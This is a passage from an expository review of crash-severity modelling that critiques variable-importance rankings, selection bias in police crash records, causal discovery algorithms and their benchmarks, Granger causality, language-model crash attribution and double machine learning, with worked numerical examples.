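Ye, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient road safety modeling through spatially disaggregated explainable AI*, trained separate random forests for urban and rural crashes in the English county of Kent and reported accuracies of 93.0% and 92.5%. That is surprisingly high, since Le's model had only a modest AUC on data from the same national system. Ye and colleagues also had details of vehicles and drivers, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that, if a two-vehicle crash supplies two rows, a random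 split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set, where the forest could match it to the first by coordinates and time. They warn repeatedly against causal readings, for example of the link between roundabouts and deaths, but then propose lower speed limits on risky rural roads, solar lighting at bends and separate signal phases for right turns.

Some of these measures may well work. A road authority should judge red-light cameras and lower speed limits by the research on them, to which the rankings add little.

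### What the top variables can tell a road authority

The table groups some of the highly ranked variables by their likely role. The groupings are based on general knowledge of crashes, because the studies' data could not show these roles.

| Variable | Likely role | Useful for | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Cause, and proxy for road type | Finding roads where crashes are severe | How much a lower limit would help on the same road |
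| City, village or township | Proxy for speeds, road design and distance to hospital | Deciding where to look | Which of these to change |
| Signal violation | Cause, and mediator for signal timing or road layout | Describing how fatal crashes happen | Whether cameras would prevent them |
| Number of vehicles | Mediator: road layout affects who hits what | Estimating severity after a first report | What would prevent single-vehicle crashes |
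| Number of casualties | Consequence | Describing the crash afterwards | Anything about prevention |
| Police attendance | Consequence | Checking how reporting works | Anything about prevention |

The two consequences stayed in the models even though the researchers were looking for such problems. Le removed variables that describe the outcome but kept police attendance. Lee and colleagues admit that the number of casualties may partly reflect severity itself, but they kept it, and it ranked near the top for both serious and fatal crashes.

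Some variables shift the predicted severity in a direction that would be absurd to treat as safety advice. In Ohio, "following too closely" lowers the predicted severity, presumably because tailgating tends to end in low-speed rear-end collisions. In Britain, dry roads and fine weather raise it, which Le attributes to drivers going faster in good conditions.

The Ohio ranking also includes the driver's age, the occupants' average age and the youngest occupant's age. Predicted severity rises with the youngest occupant's age but falls with the driver's age. Castellani and colleagues attribute the second result to reckless young drivers. But the average vehicle carried 1.35 people, so at least 65% of vehicles held only one, and in those vehicles all three ages are the same. When a lone driver is older, the youngest occupant is older too, so neither result can be interpreted on its own.

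### How rankings change

A variable has to vary in the data to score highly. In Kent, the speed limit ranks first for rural crashes and ninth for urban ones. Ye and colleagues argue that congestion and signals hold urban speeds down whatever the limit is. Another possible reason is that urban limits vary less. If every street in a town had a 30 mph limit, the speed limit would score zero, even if lowering it to 20 mph would save many lives.

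A variable's rank also depends on how its importance is scored. Castellani and colleagues gave each categorical variable the score of its highest-scoring category. Summing the category scores would have favoured variables with many categories. Lee and colleagues compared SHAP values from the forest with marginal effects from an ordinal regression, and treated a variable that stood out in both as robust. "Failure to drive safely" was their most consistent factor, but the two methods gave conflicting results for it. In the regression, it raised the probability of the two mildest severity levels compared with crossing the centre line, while in the forest it contributed to predictions of serious and fatal crashes. Lee and colleagues also report that traffic violations raised the probability of both the mildest level and death. The regression they describe cannot produce this result, because each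 coefficient shifts crashes towards one end of the scale.

Real agreement between the two methods would not have ruled out confounding, because both used the same nine columns of data, which did not include speed limits, lighting or traffic volume.

Equally accurate models can also differ in which variables they use and how they rank them. In the four Ohio samples, the best models had AUCs between 83.3% and 85.3% but used from 22 to 100 features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures differences in ranking on standard test data unrelated to crashes. It compares the ranking from the best tree with the ranking from 10,000 nearly optimal trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on the "anneal" data set and −0.22 on bank data. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised these figures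 to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64.

Because of such disagreement, Fisher and colleagues report importance as a range over many good models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that a range is better than a single figure.

Unrecorded variables can still make the range misleading. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, show this with data on loan defaults. The percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance looked important when it was the only feature. As they added other features, its range came to include zero, while an external risk score stayed important. In their remedy, the analyst sets a limit on how badly a model could fit the recorded data because of what is missing, then widens the set of models to match and reports the range over all of them. If the limit is right, the range very probably contains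 the importance the variable would have in a complete data set. That is still predictive importance, and choosing the limit takes knowledge from outside the data.

### Asking a model "what if?"

Another way to get advice from a predictive model is to edit its input and see how the prediction changes. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with a language model in *Learning Traffic Crashes as Language*. They turned 19,340 crash records from Washington State into short texts and trained versions of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, to predict injuries, severity and crash type. On a test set balanced by number of injuries, the largest version predicted the correct severity level, out of five, 43.6% of the time, compared with 34.7% for the best conventional model.

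For the "what-if" analysis, Fan and colleagues took 842 test records, 63 of which involved alcohol. They picked another 63 at random from the rest, rewrote them as involving alcohol, and ran the model again. It predicted 10% more serious-injury crashes and 200% more fatal ones. Doubling the work-zone records in the same way raised predicted serious-injury crashes by 42%, and doubling the icy ones raised them by 27%. They write that no earlier model could answer such questions, and that the results show the influence of these factors on the likelihood and severity of crashes.

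Anyone can edit the input of any model, including a logistic regression, but editing the mention of drinking in a text leaves its other details unchanged. Those details include whether the driver wore a seat belt, committed a violation or was thrown from the vehicle, all of which drinking can affect. The edited text may therefore describe a drunk driver who behaved just as a sober one would. The test set also keeps its 842 crashes, so the analysis cannot measure how drinking affects the likelihood of a crash, although much of the harm from drink-driving comes from crashes that would otherwise never have happened.

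The invented snow table shows how far off such an edit can be. Suppose somebody changes "dry" to "snow" in all 500 dry records and leaves the speeds as they were. A perfect model then predicts 6% for the 100 slow cars and 10% for the 400 fast ones, or 9.2% overall, up from 3.6%. The apparent effect of snow is 5.6 percentage points, compared with a total effect of 3.2, because the edited records leave out the way drivers slow down in snow.

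Editing an input and averaging the new predictions correctly estimates that variable's causal effect if the model is accurate, the records are representative and the other fields are the right control variables. Under those conditions, the method is the same as adjusting for confounders. Whether the estimate is causal therefore depends on the choice of fields, and Fan and colleagues chose theirs to describe each crash as fully as possible. The predicted 200% rise in fatal crashes may also be based on very few cases, since the edit changed only 63 records.

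### Who gets into the records

Before most of these studies appeared, Mannering, Bhat and colleagues (2020) argued in *Big Data, Traditional Data and the Tradeoffs between Prediction and Causality* that analysts usually have to give up some predictive accuracy to learn about causes, or the reverse, and often choose a method without considering this tradeoff. The paper compares four families of methods.

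| Family | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional statistical models, as in the American *Highway Safety Manual* | Easy to apply with modest data | Biased estimates, and few tests against later years |
| Models for endogeneity and heterogeneity | Better on both prediction and causes | Need detailed data and are hard to apply |
| Data-driven methods, such as machine learning | High accuracy, very large data sets | Little insight into causes |
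| Causal-inference models | Designed to identify causes | Weak predictions from few variables |

Endogeneity here means unrecorded confounding. For example, people who do not wear seat belts may also drive more aggressively, so comparing belted and unbelted drivers mixes the effect of the belt with the effect of driving style. Researchers use joint models of belt use and injury to try to separate the two effects. Heterogeneity means that a variable's effect differs from crash to crash for unrecorded reasons.

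Their main example of selection bias is a mountain pass in heavy snow. Some people stay at home or travel another way, and those who still drive may take more risks in general. To use invented numbers, suppose 4% of cautious drivers' crashes and 12% of risk-takers' crashes are severe, whatever the weather. In dry conditions each group has half the crashes, so 8% of all crashes are severe. In snow, three out of four cautious drivers stay at home, while all the risk-takers still drive. If the crash rate of those still driving rises by the same proportion in both groups, risk-takers now have four crashes for every one by a cautious driver, and 10.4% of all crashes are severe. Snow appears to make crashes more severe, although it has no effect on severity in this example.

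Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because the data contain only crashes. Suppose 5% of drivers are drunk in any weather. On dry roads, sober drivers have 1 crash per 100,000 trips and drunk drivers have 10. On ice, the figures are 10 and 20. Drunk drivers then account for 34% of crashes on dry roads but under 10% of those on ice, because ice also makes many sober drivers crash. If drunk drivers' crashes are more severe, dry roads will look dangerous in the database. This could explain Le's finding about dry roads just as well as faster driving does, and crash records alone cannot show which explanation is right.

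Mannering and colleagues do not claim to know the size or direction of the bias, and they knew of no study that had measured how much safe drivers avoid dangerous roads. Drivers who crash often may have mostly minor crashes, and even the safest drivers sometimes crash, so a sample could happen to cover the whole range of drivers. Unreported minor crashes also distort the data, and reporting rules differ between databases. About 85% of the Ohio crashes had no apparent injury, a category missing from the British data, so it is risky to compare the two rankings directly. For instance, city locations lower the predicted severity in Ohio, while urban areas raise it in Britain.

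In the same paper, Mannering and colleagues defend prediction. Some supporters of causal methods say that no prediction is better than one from a flawed causal model, but Mannering and colleagues argue that these supporters rarely offer evidence for this and overlook the benefits of being able to predict at all. Their point is fair for decisions that require only a forecast. They also describe the limits of forecasts that ignore causes. For example, newer cars with better safety features may encourage more people to drive in bad weather, and a model trained on the earlier mix of drivers would then predict badly.

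Their reasons for setting aside causal inference are less convincing. They say that crash researchers had rarely used it and that it typically does not work with individual crash records. The second claim fits studies that compare whole regions over time, but researchers can also adjust for confounders using individual records.

They hoped for hybrid approaches that combine data-driven and statistical methods with strong attention to causes and expert knowledge. Later studies have been readier to combine methods than to attend to causes. Lee and colleagues use regression alongside machine learning, as proposed, but both methods look for associations. Castellani and colleagues present their analysis's lack of explicit domain knowledge as a strength, and they treat its agreement with earlier research as confirmation. If the earlier studies used similar police data, they may share the same biases.

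### Where prediction is enough

A forecast is enough when a decision depends on what is likely to happen and does not involve changing a predictor. Emergency dispatch is the clearest example. Among 1,000 British crashes like those in Le's data, 233 would be severe. At a cut-off of 0.35, the model would flag about 430 crashes, including 141 of the severe ones, while 430 crashes picked at random would include about 100. Whether identifying 41 additional severe crashes justifies the system depends on the consequences of false alarms and on what dispatchers already learn from callers. Le's model would first have to be retrained without police attendance as a predictor, because when a call comes in, nobody yet knows whether police will attend.

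Real-time warnings can also be useful without identifying causes, because a tow truck waiting near a high-risk road segment can clear a crash sooner. *Predicting Real-time Crash Risks during Hurricane Evacuation Using Connected Vehicle Data* (Syed and Hasan, 2023) covers 291 miles of Interstate 10 in Louisiana over three days of evacuation before Hurricane Ida. The study divided the road into 124 segments and used weather data along with speed and acceleration data from 31,186 vehicles in five-minute intervals. There were 376 crashes, and the best models had a recall of 0.91.

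Recall alone does not show that such a system is practical. Only about 0.2% of the intervals contained a crash. In 10,000 intervals with 20 crashes, a recall of 0.91 would catch 18, but a false-alarm rate of 5% would add 499 false alarms. That might be acceptable for moving a tow truck a few miles, but drivers would soon ignore a warning sign that was wrong 96% of the time. Before lowering the speed limit in response to an alarm, traffic managers would also need to know whether slower traffic prevents crashes there. Uneven speeds may predict a crash only because a queue has already formed ahead.

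Road agencies can also use a model to rank junctions by expected severe crashes and decide which to inspect first. For this purpose, a proxy such as location is as useful as a variable that causes crashes. To decide what to build at a junction, agencies need evidence about the effect of each measure.

Importance scores can also help identify variables that need precise measurement, as Fisher and colleagues suggest. If a dispatch model's predictions depend heavily on the number of vehicles, call handlers should record it carefully. The scores can expose mistakes in the data too, because a variable that ranks suspiciously high, like the number of casualties in Cheongju, may be a consequence of the crash that the analyst forgot to remove.

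## Causal discovery from crash records

Every causal calculation so far has started from a causal graph that somebody supplied. Causal discovery means inferring the graph from data, with or without help from experts. The two-county example showed that two columns of data alone cannot determine the direction of an arrow. But with three or more columns, an algorithm can test for independences that some graphs imply and others don't.

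### The PC algorithm on four crash variables

*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains the PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods, with a graph of four abstract variables. The same graph fits four columns of an invented crash database: whether the road was icy, whether the driver was drunk, whether the vehicle left the road, and whether the crash was severe. Ice and drinking each make the vehicle more likely to leave the road, and they affect severity only in that way.

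| Road | Driver | Crashes | Left the road | Severe, left the road | Severe, stayed on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Sober | 400 | 40 | 12 of 40 | 36 of 360 |
| Dry | Drunk | 100 | 40 | 12 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| Ice | Sober | 400 | 160 | 48 of 160 | 24 of 240 |
| Ice | Drunk | 100 | 70 | 21 of 70 | 3 of 30 |

PC starts from the table alone, here with the shares taken as exact.

1. **Connect everything.** Four variables make six pairs, so the graph begins with six edges and no arrowheads.
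2. **Remove edges between independent variables.** A fifth of the drivers are drunk on dry roads and a fifth on ice, so the edge between ice and drinking goes. The other five pairs are associated. For example, 19.2% of crashes on ice are severe, compared with 13.2% on dry roads.
3. **Test again with other variables held fixed.** Among vehicles that left the road, 30% of crashes are severe, on ice and dry roads alike. Among those that stayed on it, the figure is 10% on both. The edge between ice and severity goes, and the same figures remove the one between drinking and severity. Three edges remain, all of them meeting at "left the road".
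4. **Find the colliders.** Ice and drinking both connect to leaving the road, and they were independent without holding it fixed. If leaving the road were a mediator between them or their common cause, they would have been associated. It must be their common effect, so PC draws ice → left road ← drinking.
5. **Propagate the directions.** An arrow from severity to leaving the road would create another collider, between ice and severity. Step 3 rules that out, because ice and severity became independent only when leaving the road was fixed. The last arrow is therefore left road → severity.

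This time PC recovers the whole graph. Without the drinking column it would find only that ice and severity are independent once leaving the road is fixed, and three graphs imply exactly that:

- ice → left road → severity
- ice ← left road ← severity
- ice ← left road → severity

PC then leaves both edges without arrowheads. Such a set of graphs is called an equivalence class. According to Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden (2022), in *D'ya Like DAGs?*, two graphs belong to the same class when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between unconnected causes. An engineer needs to know which graph is right, because a barrier that keeps vehicles on the road would reduce severity in the first and third graphs but not in the second. We know from outside the data that leaving the road does not cause ice, so the first arrow must start at ice, and step 5 then gives the direction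 of the other edge.

### What PC assumes

PC gives the right class only if there are no hidden common causes and the test results are correct. Each variable must also be independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are fixed. Finally, the data must be faithful to the graph, meaning that no two variables are independent by coincidence, for example because two effects cancel.

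The earlier snow table violates this last assumption, because the harm done by snow exactly cancels the benefit of driving slowly in it. PC would remove the edge between speed and severity in step 2. Weather is associated with both, and PC did not hold it fixed when removing that edge, so step 4 would produce speed → weather ← severity, which wrongly makes speed and injury severity causes of the weather.

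Exact cancellation is rare, but drivers who take more care in dangerous places produce partial cancellation, which can look like independence in a test on limited data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) point out in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that faithfulness also cannot be tested. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* notes that one wrong test result can affect the whole graph, and that the graph can depend on the order of the columns. The PC-stable variant reduces this dependence by finishing all tests of a given size before removing any edges.

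### Hidden causes, scores and noise

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for hidden common causes. Suppose risk-taking, which no police form records, makes some drivers both skip the seat belt and speed. Two other columns show whether the car has a belt reminder, which affects only belt use, and the speed limit, which affects only speed. The reminder is independent of speed but becomes associated with it once belt use is held fixed. Belt use is therefore a collider, so FCI puts an arrowhead at the belt end of the edge between belt use and speed. The same reasoning with the speed limit puts an arrowhead at the speed end. An edge with two arrowheads means neither variable causes the other and something unrecorded causes both.

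Without columns like the reminder and the speed limit, FCI would mark both ends of the edge with a circle, meaning "unknown". FCI assumes less than PC and usually returns fewer definite arrows.

Score-based search replaces the series of tests with one score for each graph, typically

score(G) = log P(data | G) − λ · (number of parameters in G)

where λ sets the penalty for complexity. Greedy Equivalence Search adds edges for as long as the score rises, and then removes edges for as long as that raises it further. Like PC, it assumes no hidden common causes. All graphs in an equivalence class get the same score, so the search leaves the same directions open.

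To choose within a class, an algorithm must assume something about the form of the relationships. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise that does not follow a bell curve. It again assumes no hidden common causes. Suppose cars hit a wall at 40 or 60 mph, equally often, and the crush depth in centimetres equals the speed randomly plus or minus 10. A line that predicts crush from speed is off by 10 at either speed. A line that predicts speed from crush is exactly right at depths of 30 and 70 but off by 10 at a depth of 50, so its error depends on the crush depth. Only the true direction, from speed to crush, gives an error unrelated to the predictor. If speed and noise both followed bell curves, the error would be unrelated to the predictor in both directions, so the method could not tell them apart.

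Most columns in a crash database hold yes-or-no answers or one of a few categories. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. This assumption is false for a yes-or-no injury code, the most important outcome, because the possible errors depend on the predicted value.

NOTEARS, published in 2018, turns the search over separate graphs into one smooth optimisation. It puts the strengths of all possible arrows into a table of weights W and minimises the average squared error of predicting each variable from the others:

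(1/n) · ‖X − XW‖²

The constraint is a second function of the weights, which is zero only when the graph has no loops. But squared error depends on the units of measurement. For two variables, Reisach and colleagues show that the error of A → B is Var(A) + Var(B | A), which is smaller than the error of B → A whenever A has the smaller variance.

In the wall example, speed has a variance of 100 and crush depth a variance of 200. The error is 100 + 100 = 200 for speed → crush and 200 + 50 = 250 for crush → speed, so minimising the error gives the right arrow. If the same speeds are converted to kilometres per hour, the errors become about 359 and 330, and minimising the error gives the wrong arrow, crush → speed.

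### Benchmarks that reward an artefact

Researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated data because they then know the true graph. NOTEARS had done remarkably well on such tests, and Reisach and colleagues investigated why. In a typical simulation, each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues measured this tendency with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations.

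They then wrote a deliberately crude method for comparison, which sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on those before it, and drops the weak predictors. On the raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse and the crude method did no better than ordering the variables at random. In a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Rescaling does not fully fix a simulated benchmark, because simulated causal chains also leave a pattern in the correlations that an algorithm can exploit.

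Crash databases contain variables measured in different units. *Causal Analysis and Classification of Traffic Crash Injury Severity* (Chakraborty, Gates and Sinha, 2021) describes a large set of Texas interstate crashes in which the standard deviation is 0.16 for the yes-or-no column "fatal or severe injury", 0.37 for "dry surface", and 63,631 for vehicles per day. Sorting these variables by variance, from lowest to highest, would put injury before dry surface and traffic volume last, as a possible effect of both.

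Newer evaluations add real data. *CausalArena* (2026) compares algorithms on 13 real datasets with published causal graphs, on subjects such as concrete strength, ozone and cell signalling, and finds that the ranking from synthetic tests "does not carry over". Seven of the datasets include data from interventions. Adding that data improved four of the methods, left two nearly unchanged and made one worse. *TabCausal* (2026) introduces one of the methods that improved and reports that it had the highest average F1 score on the same 13 datasets. F1 combines precision and recall for the graph's arrows, and a perfect graph scores 1. Another method, DAS, averaged 0.18.

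None of the 13 datasets describes crashes, and few benchmarks of any kind let researchers check an arrow by changing the variable it starts from. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) singles out the protein data, which include interventions, and Causal Chambers, laboratory devices in which a computer sets the variables. Researchers can similarly change variables when they test driving software in simulation, but they can't do so with fatal crashes. Medicine has the same difficulty. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 studies in *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research* and found widespread unmeasured confounding, reliance on unvalidated assumptions, and no standard way to validate a graph.

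### Crash records against the assumptions

In the four-column example, drunk drivers made up the same share of crashes on dry roads as on ice. This will seldom be true in real databases. Because they contain only crashes, drunk drivers can make up a much smaller share on ice than on dry roads even if drunk driving is equally common on both, as an earlier calculation showed.

With such records, PC keeps the edge between ice and drinking in step 2. Step 4 then finds no collider between unconnected causes, so step 5 has no direction to propagate. All four remaining edges lack arrowheads, and eight graphs fit the data, including two in which the severe injury causes the vehicle to leave the road. FCI, which allows for selection, would put circles at both ends of every edge, which is correct but gives the engineer no causal directions.

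Sampling drivers instead of crashes avoids this particular selection. *Uncovering Probabilistic Crash Risk Among Coach Drivers Using a Bayesian Network*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, linked violation and crash records for 9,894 coach drivers in Shanghai, most of whom had not crashed. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows, without loops, in which each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. The arrows are causal only if the assumptions behind them hold.

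Coarse categories can make PC keep edges it should remove. Suppose severity depends on how fast a vehicle leaves the road. Half of fast departures and 10% of slow ones end in a severe crash, and three quarters of departures are fast on dry roads, compared with one quarter on ice. Then 40% of departures on dry roads and 20% on ice end in a severe crash. If the form records only whether the vehicle left the road, PC keeps an edge between ice and severity, although ice affects severity only through how vehicles leave the road.

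Rare outcomes have the opposite effect. PC removes an edge whenever a test fails to find an association, and with few severe crashes, many tests will miss real associations. For example, if a road feature doubles the chance of a severe outcome from 2% to 4%, and a database has 500 crashes with the feature and 500 without it, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the difference more than half the time. PC would then remove the edge between a real cause and its effect. Splitting the crashes into smaller groups in step 3 makes this error even more likely.

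A database of a million crashes has enough severe cases, but at that size even a difference between 3.0% and 3.1% can be statistically significant. Small coding errors are then enough to create a difference that keeps an edge in the graph.

### Granger causality and the Texas study

Chakraborty and colleagues used a different idea of cause, Granger causality. They collected records of 156,166 crashes on urban and suburban interstates in Texas from 2014 to 2019. Of these crashes, 3% were fatal or severe, 28% involved a lesser or possible injury, and 69% caused only property damage. They ranked 24 variables by Granger causality, kept the top 17, and trained four kinds of classifier to predict severity.

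The economist Clive Granger developed his test for time series, which are repeated measurements of the same quantities. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of X helps to predict Y beyond what the past of Y already tells. Other series, Z, can be included too. The test compares two regressions:

Yₜ = a + (terms in past Y and Z) + εₜ

Yₜ = a′ + (terms in past Y, Z and X) + ε′ₜ

G = ln[Var(ε) / Var(ε′)]

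If adding the past of X cuts the error variance by 10%, G is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. If adding it does not help, G is zero. G is leave-one-out importance applied to the past of X, so it measures predictive importance. The time order rules out some mistakes, since this evening's crashes cannot cause this morning's snow, but it does not rule out confounding. Salt trucks leave the depot before a storm, so their departures would help predict the evening's crashes. In a regression that omits the weather forecast, the departures would therefore Granger-cause the crashes.

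Separate crashes also do not form a time series. Each row describes different vehicles in a different place, and the paper does not explain how the rows were made into a series. It reports an optimal lag of 4, so the model predicted each value from the previous four. If the rows were in date order, those four would cover about 80 minutes, since the data average one crash every 20 minutes across 59 counties. The test would then measure whether the speed limit at a crash in Houston helps predict the severity of a later crash in Dallas, without using the speed limit at the Dallas crash. If the researchers instead averaged the crashes by day or month, the lag would be in days or months, and the scores would describe changes across the whole network.

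The paper calls Granger causality widely used "especially for static data", although its definition of the method requires a time series. It also notes that the method fails to capture the correct causal structure in dynamical systems. In a conference version with the same title, Chakraborty, Gates and Chakravorty (2022) repeat the claim about static data and still don't explain how they ordered the crashes.

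Speed limit, surface and weather conditions, traffic volume, work zones and carpool lanes ranked among the most influential of the 24 variables. None of the 24 describes the driver, so age, drinking, seat belt use and actual speed are all potential hidden causes.

As evidence for the ranking, Chakraborty and colleagues point out that classifiers with 17 variables performed comparably to those with all 24. The table shows how the number of correctly identified crashes changed. The neural network row comes from the 2022 conference slides.

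| Classifier | Fatal or severe | Lesser or possible injury | Property damage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| Random forest | Fell | About the same | Rose |
| XGBoost (a sequence of trees) | Fell considerably | About the same | Rose |
| Neural network | Rose | Rose | Fell |

All three tree-based models became worse at detecting the crashes that Chakraborty and colleagues call the costliest and most important. They attribute this to having ranked the variables on the full, unbalanced data, which made the ranking mostly reflect what matters for property-damage crashes. This explanation is plausible and fits how a predictive ranking would behave.

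Even similar performance in every row would not have confirmed the causal ranking, because dropping the seven weakest predictors should leave accuracy about the same whether or not the other 17 are causes. Some variables also vary too little to matter much to a classifier, however large their causal effect. For example, only about 0.1% of the crashes happened where the right shoulder was narrower than six feet. The study did not compare its 17 variables with 17 chosen by simple correlation, and it did not test any intervention.

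### Arrows from experts

When the data do not determine an arrow in the causal graph, an analyst can ask an expert. *Causal relationship discovery for highway crash analysis using semi-data-driven Bayesian network* (Wang and Wang, 2025) combines expert knowledge with independence tests on 2022 data from the HuNing Highway in China. In the resulting network, date variables have no direct effect on crashes, while snow, unfavourable temperatures and medium traffic volumes are associated with higher crash probabilities. The most dangerous combination was a cold, cloudy winter weekday morning with medium traffic.

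It makes sense that the date acts only through things like weather and traffic. But if the experts had ruled out a direct arrow from the date beforehand, its absence from the result would not count as a discovery or confirm anything.

Wang and Wang compared their network with networks built by two automatic methods and with a logistic model. They report that their network was much more interpretable and scored well on fit. A graph that matches experts' beliefs will seem interpretable to them, and fit scores cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same distribution. None of the reported checks confirmed an arrow by intervention.

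Some constraints are hard to dispute, such as a ban on arrows from injuries to the weather. Others depend on how the data were recorded. An expert would probably forbid an arrow from injury to speed, but in the county where officers guessed the speed from the wreck, that arrow was correct for the recorded speed. The PC algorithm would also spread such a mistake to other edges.

Xiao and Duan's *An integrated data-driven and causality crash severity model* (2025) combines causal inference with a Bayesian neural network, which uses probability distributions for its weights instead of single values. It covers single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes in China and separates direct from indirect links to severity. The reported evidence is that the model outperforms traditional methods, which supports its predictions but not the causal links it infers. Again, the reported evidence includes no intervention.

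### Language models as a source of causes

Some researchers take causes from a language model, which is trained on far more crash studies than any one expert has read. These causes can be loosely worded. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) uses prompts for predicting crash severity that contain numbered "causal statements". One is that dynamic conditions affect severity, but the explanation beneath it is only that daylight and clear weather are "generally associated with" less severe crashes. In Le's British data, by contrast, fine weather raised the predicted severity.

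In *Advanced Crash Causation Analysis for Freeway Safety*, Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for the main cause of individual crashes. They used ChatGPT-4 to extract the key findings of 226 freeway safety studies, then trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on those findings. They gave the trained model records of crashes on Interstate 4 in Florida, with data on traffic and nearby events such as road maintenance.

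In one published example, the crash record lists the driver as under the influence, and the model outputs alcohol as the cause. In another, the record lists the crash as related to speeding and aggressive driving, and the model outputs those as the causes. In such cases the model's output mostly duplicates a judgment the police officer had already made.

Elsewhere its answers go beyond the listed inputs. It attributed 62% of 27 crashes on one stretch of road to driver distraction, which the paper says was often due to phones, navigation systems or conversation, but the inputs have no field for any of these. The paper also concludes that risky behaviour is prevalent among female drivers, although the inputs don't include the driver's sex either. The answers may reflect what the 226 studies found about crashes in general, and a road authority could easily mistake them for findings about this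 road.

To check the results, six traffic safety researchers each reviewed the model's answers for the same six crashes. They accepted the cause in 32 of the 36 judgments (88.89%) and the explanation in 31. They were asked whether the cause was reasonable and matched the literature, which the model had also learned from. Nobody compared the model's answers with an independent investigation of the crashes or tested them with an intervention.

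*CauScientist* (2026), which tests language models on causal graphs in general, has a stricter standard. It simulates both ordinary data and interventions from four well-known networks of 5 to 37 variables, such as a small model of lung disease. Because the true graph is known, every proposed arrow can be checked. But these networks were published years ago, so a language model's training data may have included the answers.

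## Estimating the effect of one variable

An analyst does not need a complete causal graph to estimate the effect of one variable. The analyst chooses the variable, called the treatment even when it is a speed limit or a crash barrier, and specifies a change to it. For example, the analyst might ask how many severe crashes a set of rural roads would have with a limit of 45 mph instead of 55. "Does speed matter?" is too vague to answer with data because it leaves out the intervention and the comparison. Lowering the limit to 45 also differs from making every car travel at 45, because some drivers ignore the limit.

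### What to adjust for and what to leave out

The other columns now matter only as possible controls. Suppose the treatment is a roadside barrier and the outcome is how severe the injuries are when a vehicle leaves the road.

| Role of the column | Example | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Affects both barrier and severity (confounder) | Sharp bend | Yes |
| Affects severity only | Driver's age | Yes, for a more precise estimate |
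| Affects the barrier only | County's road budget | No, it makes the estimate less precise |
| Carries the barrier's effect (mediator) | Object struck | No, if the total effect is wanted |
| Results from the injury | Ambulance transport | No |

Simulations in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Fuhr, Berens and Papies, 2024) agree with the advice about precision. Controls that affected only the outcome reduced the standard errors, and controls that affected only the treatment increased them.

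Pearl's backdoor criterion turns the table into a rule. Delete every arrow that leaves the treatment D. A set of controls X is sufficient if it contains no consequence of D and blocks every path that still connects D to the outcome Y. A confounder or mediator in X blocks the path it lies on. A collider blocks its path only if X leaves out both the collider and its effects. With a sufficient set, the formula from the snow example applies, with x in place of the weather:

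P(y | do(d)) = Σ P(y | d, x) · P(x)

Adjusting for everything that happened before the treatment can bias the estimate. Suppose well-funded counties build more barriers and also run hotlines for complaints about roads. Fast traffic leads to complaints and severe injuries but does not influence where counties build barriers. Complaints are then a collider, even if residents made them years before the barriers went up. Adjusting for them would create a false association between barriers and injury severity.

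The formula also depends on two conditions. Exchangeability, or ignorability, means that

Y_d ⟂ D | X

where Y_d is the outcome a crash would have had with the treatment set to d. Among crashes with the same X, those at sites with a barrier and those at sites without one must be alike in how severe they would have been under either condition. Overlap means that 0 < P(D = 1 | X = x) < 1, so that every kind of site has some chance of having a barrier and some chance of lacking one. Analysts can check overlap in the data, at least roughly. They cannot check exchangeability, because each crash reveals only one of its possible outcomes.

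### Double machine learning

Twenty yes-or-no controls have more than a million combinations, most of which would contain no crashes, so the formula is seldom usable as it stands. Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the cells with two predictive models. Its simplest version assumes

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

D = m(X) + v

where θ is the effect, g and m are unknown functions, and ε and v are noise. The procedure has five steps.

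1. Split the records at random into, say, five groups, or folds.
2. On four of them, train one model to predict Y from X and another to predict D from X.
3. In the fifth, subtract the predictions from the true values. This leaves the residuals Ỹ and D̃, the parts of the outcome and the treatment that the controls do not explain.
4. Regress one set of residuals on the other: θ̂ = Σ D̃Ỹ / Σ D̃²
5. Repeat with each fold held out in turn, and average the five estimates.

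A flexible model partly fits the noise in its training records, which distorts its residuals on those records. Holding out a fold, known as cross-fitting, avoids this. Machine learning methods also simplify their models to improve prediction, which leaves some confounding in an estimate based on a single model of the outcome. With two models, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, which is small if both errors are small.

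In the snow example, weather is the only control, D is 1 for a fast car, and Y is 1 for a severe crash. The model for D predicts 80% in dry weather and 20% in snow, and the model for Y predicts 3.6% and 6.8%. Over the 1,000 crashes, Σ D̃Ỹ is 4.8 and Σ D̃² is 160, so θ̂ is 0.03, the same three percentage points as before. The results match because speed varies equally in both kinds of weather. In general, the regression gives more weight to groups where the treatment varies more, so θ̂ can differ from the average effect if the effect differs between groups.

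Causal forests estimate how the effect differs. For a case with features x, they compute roughly the same ratio with weights,

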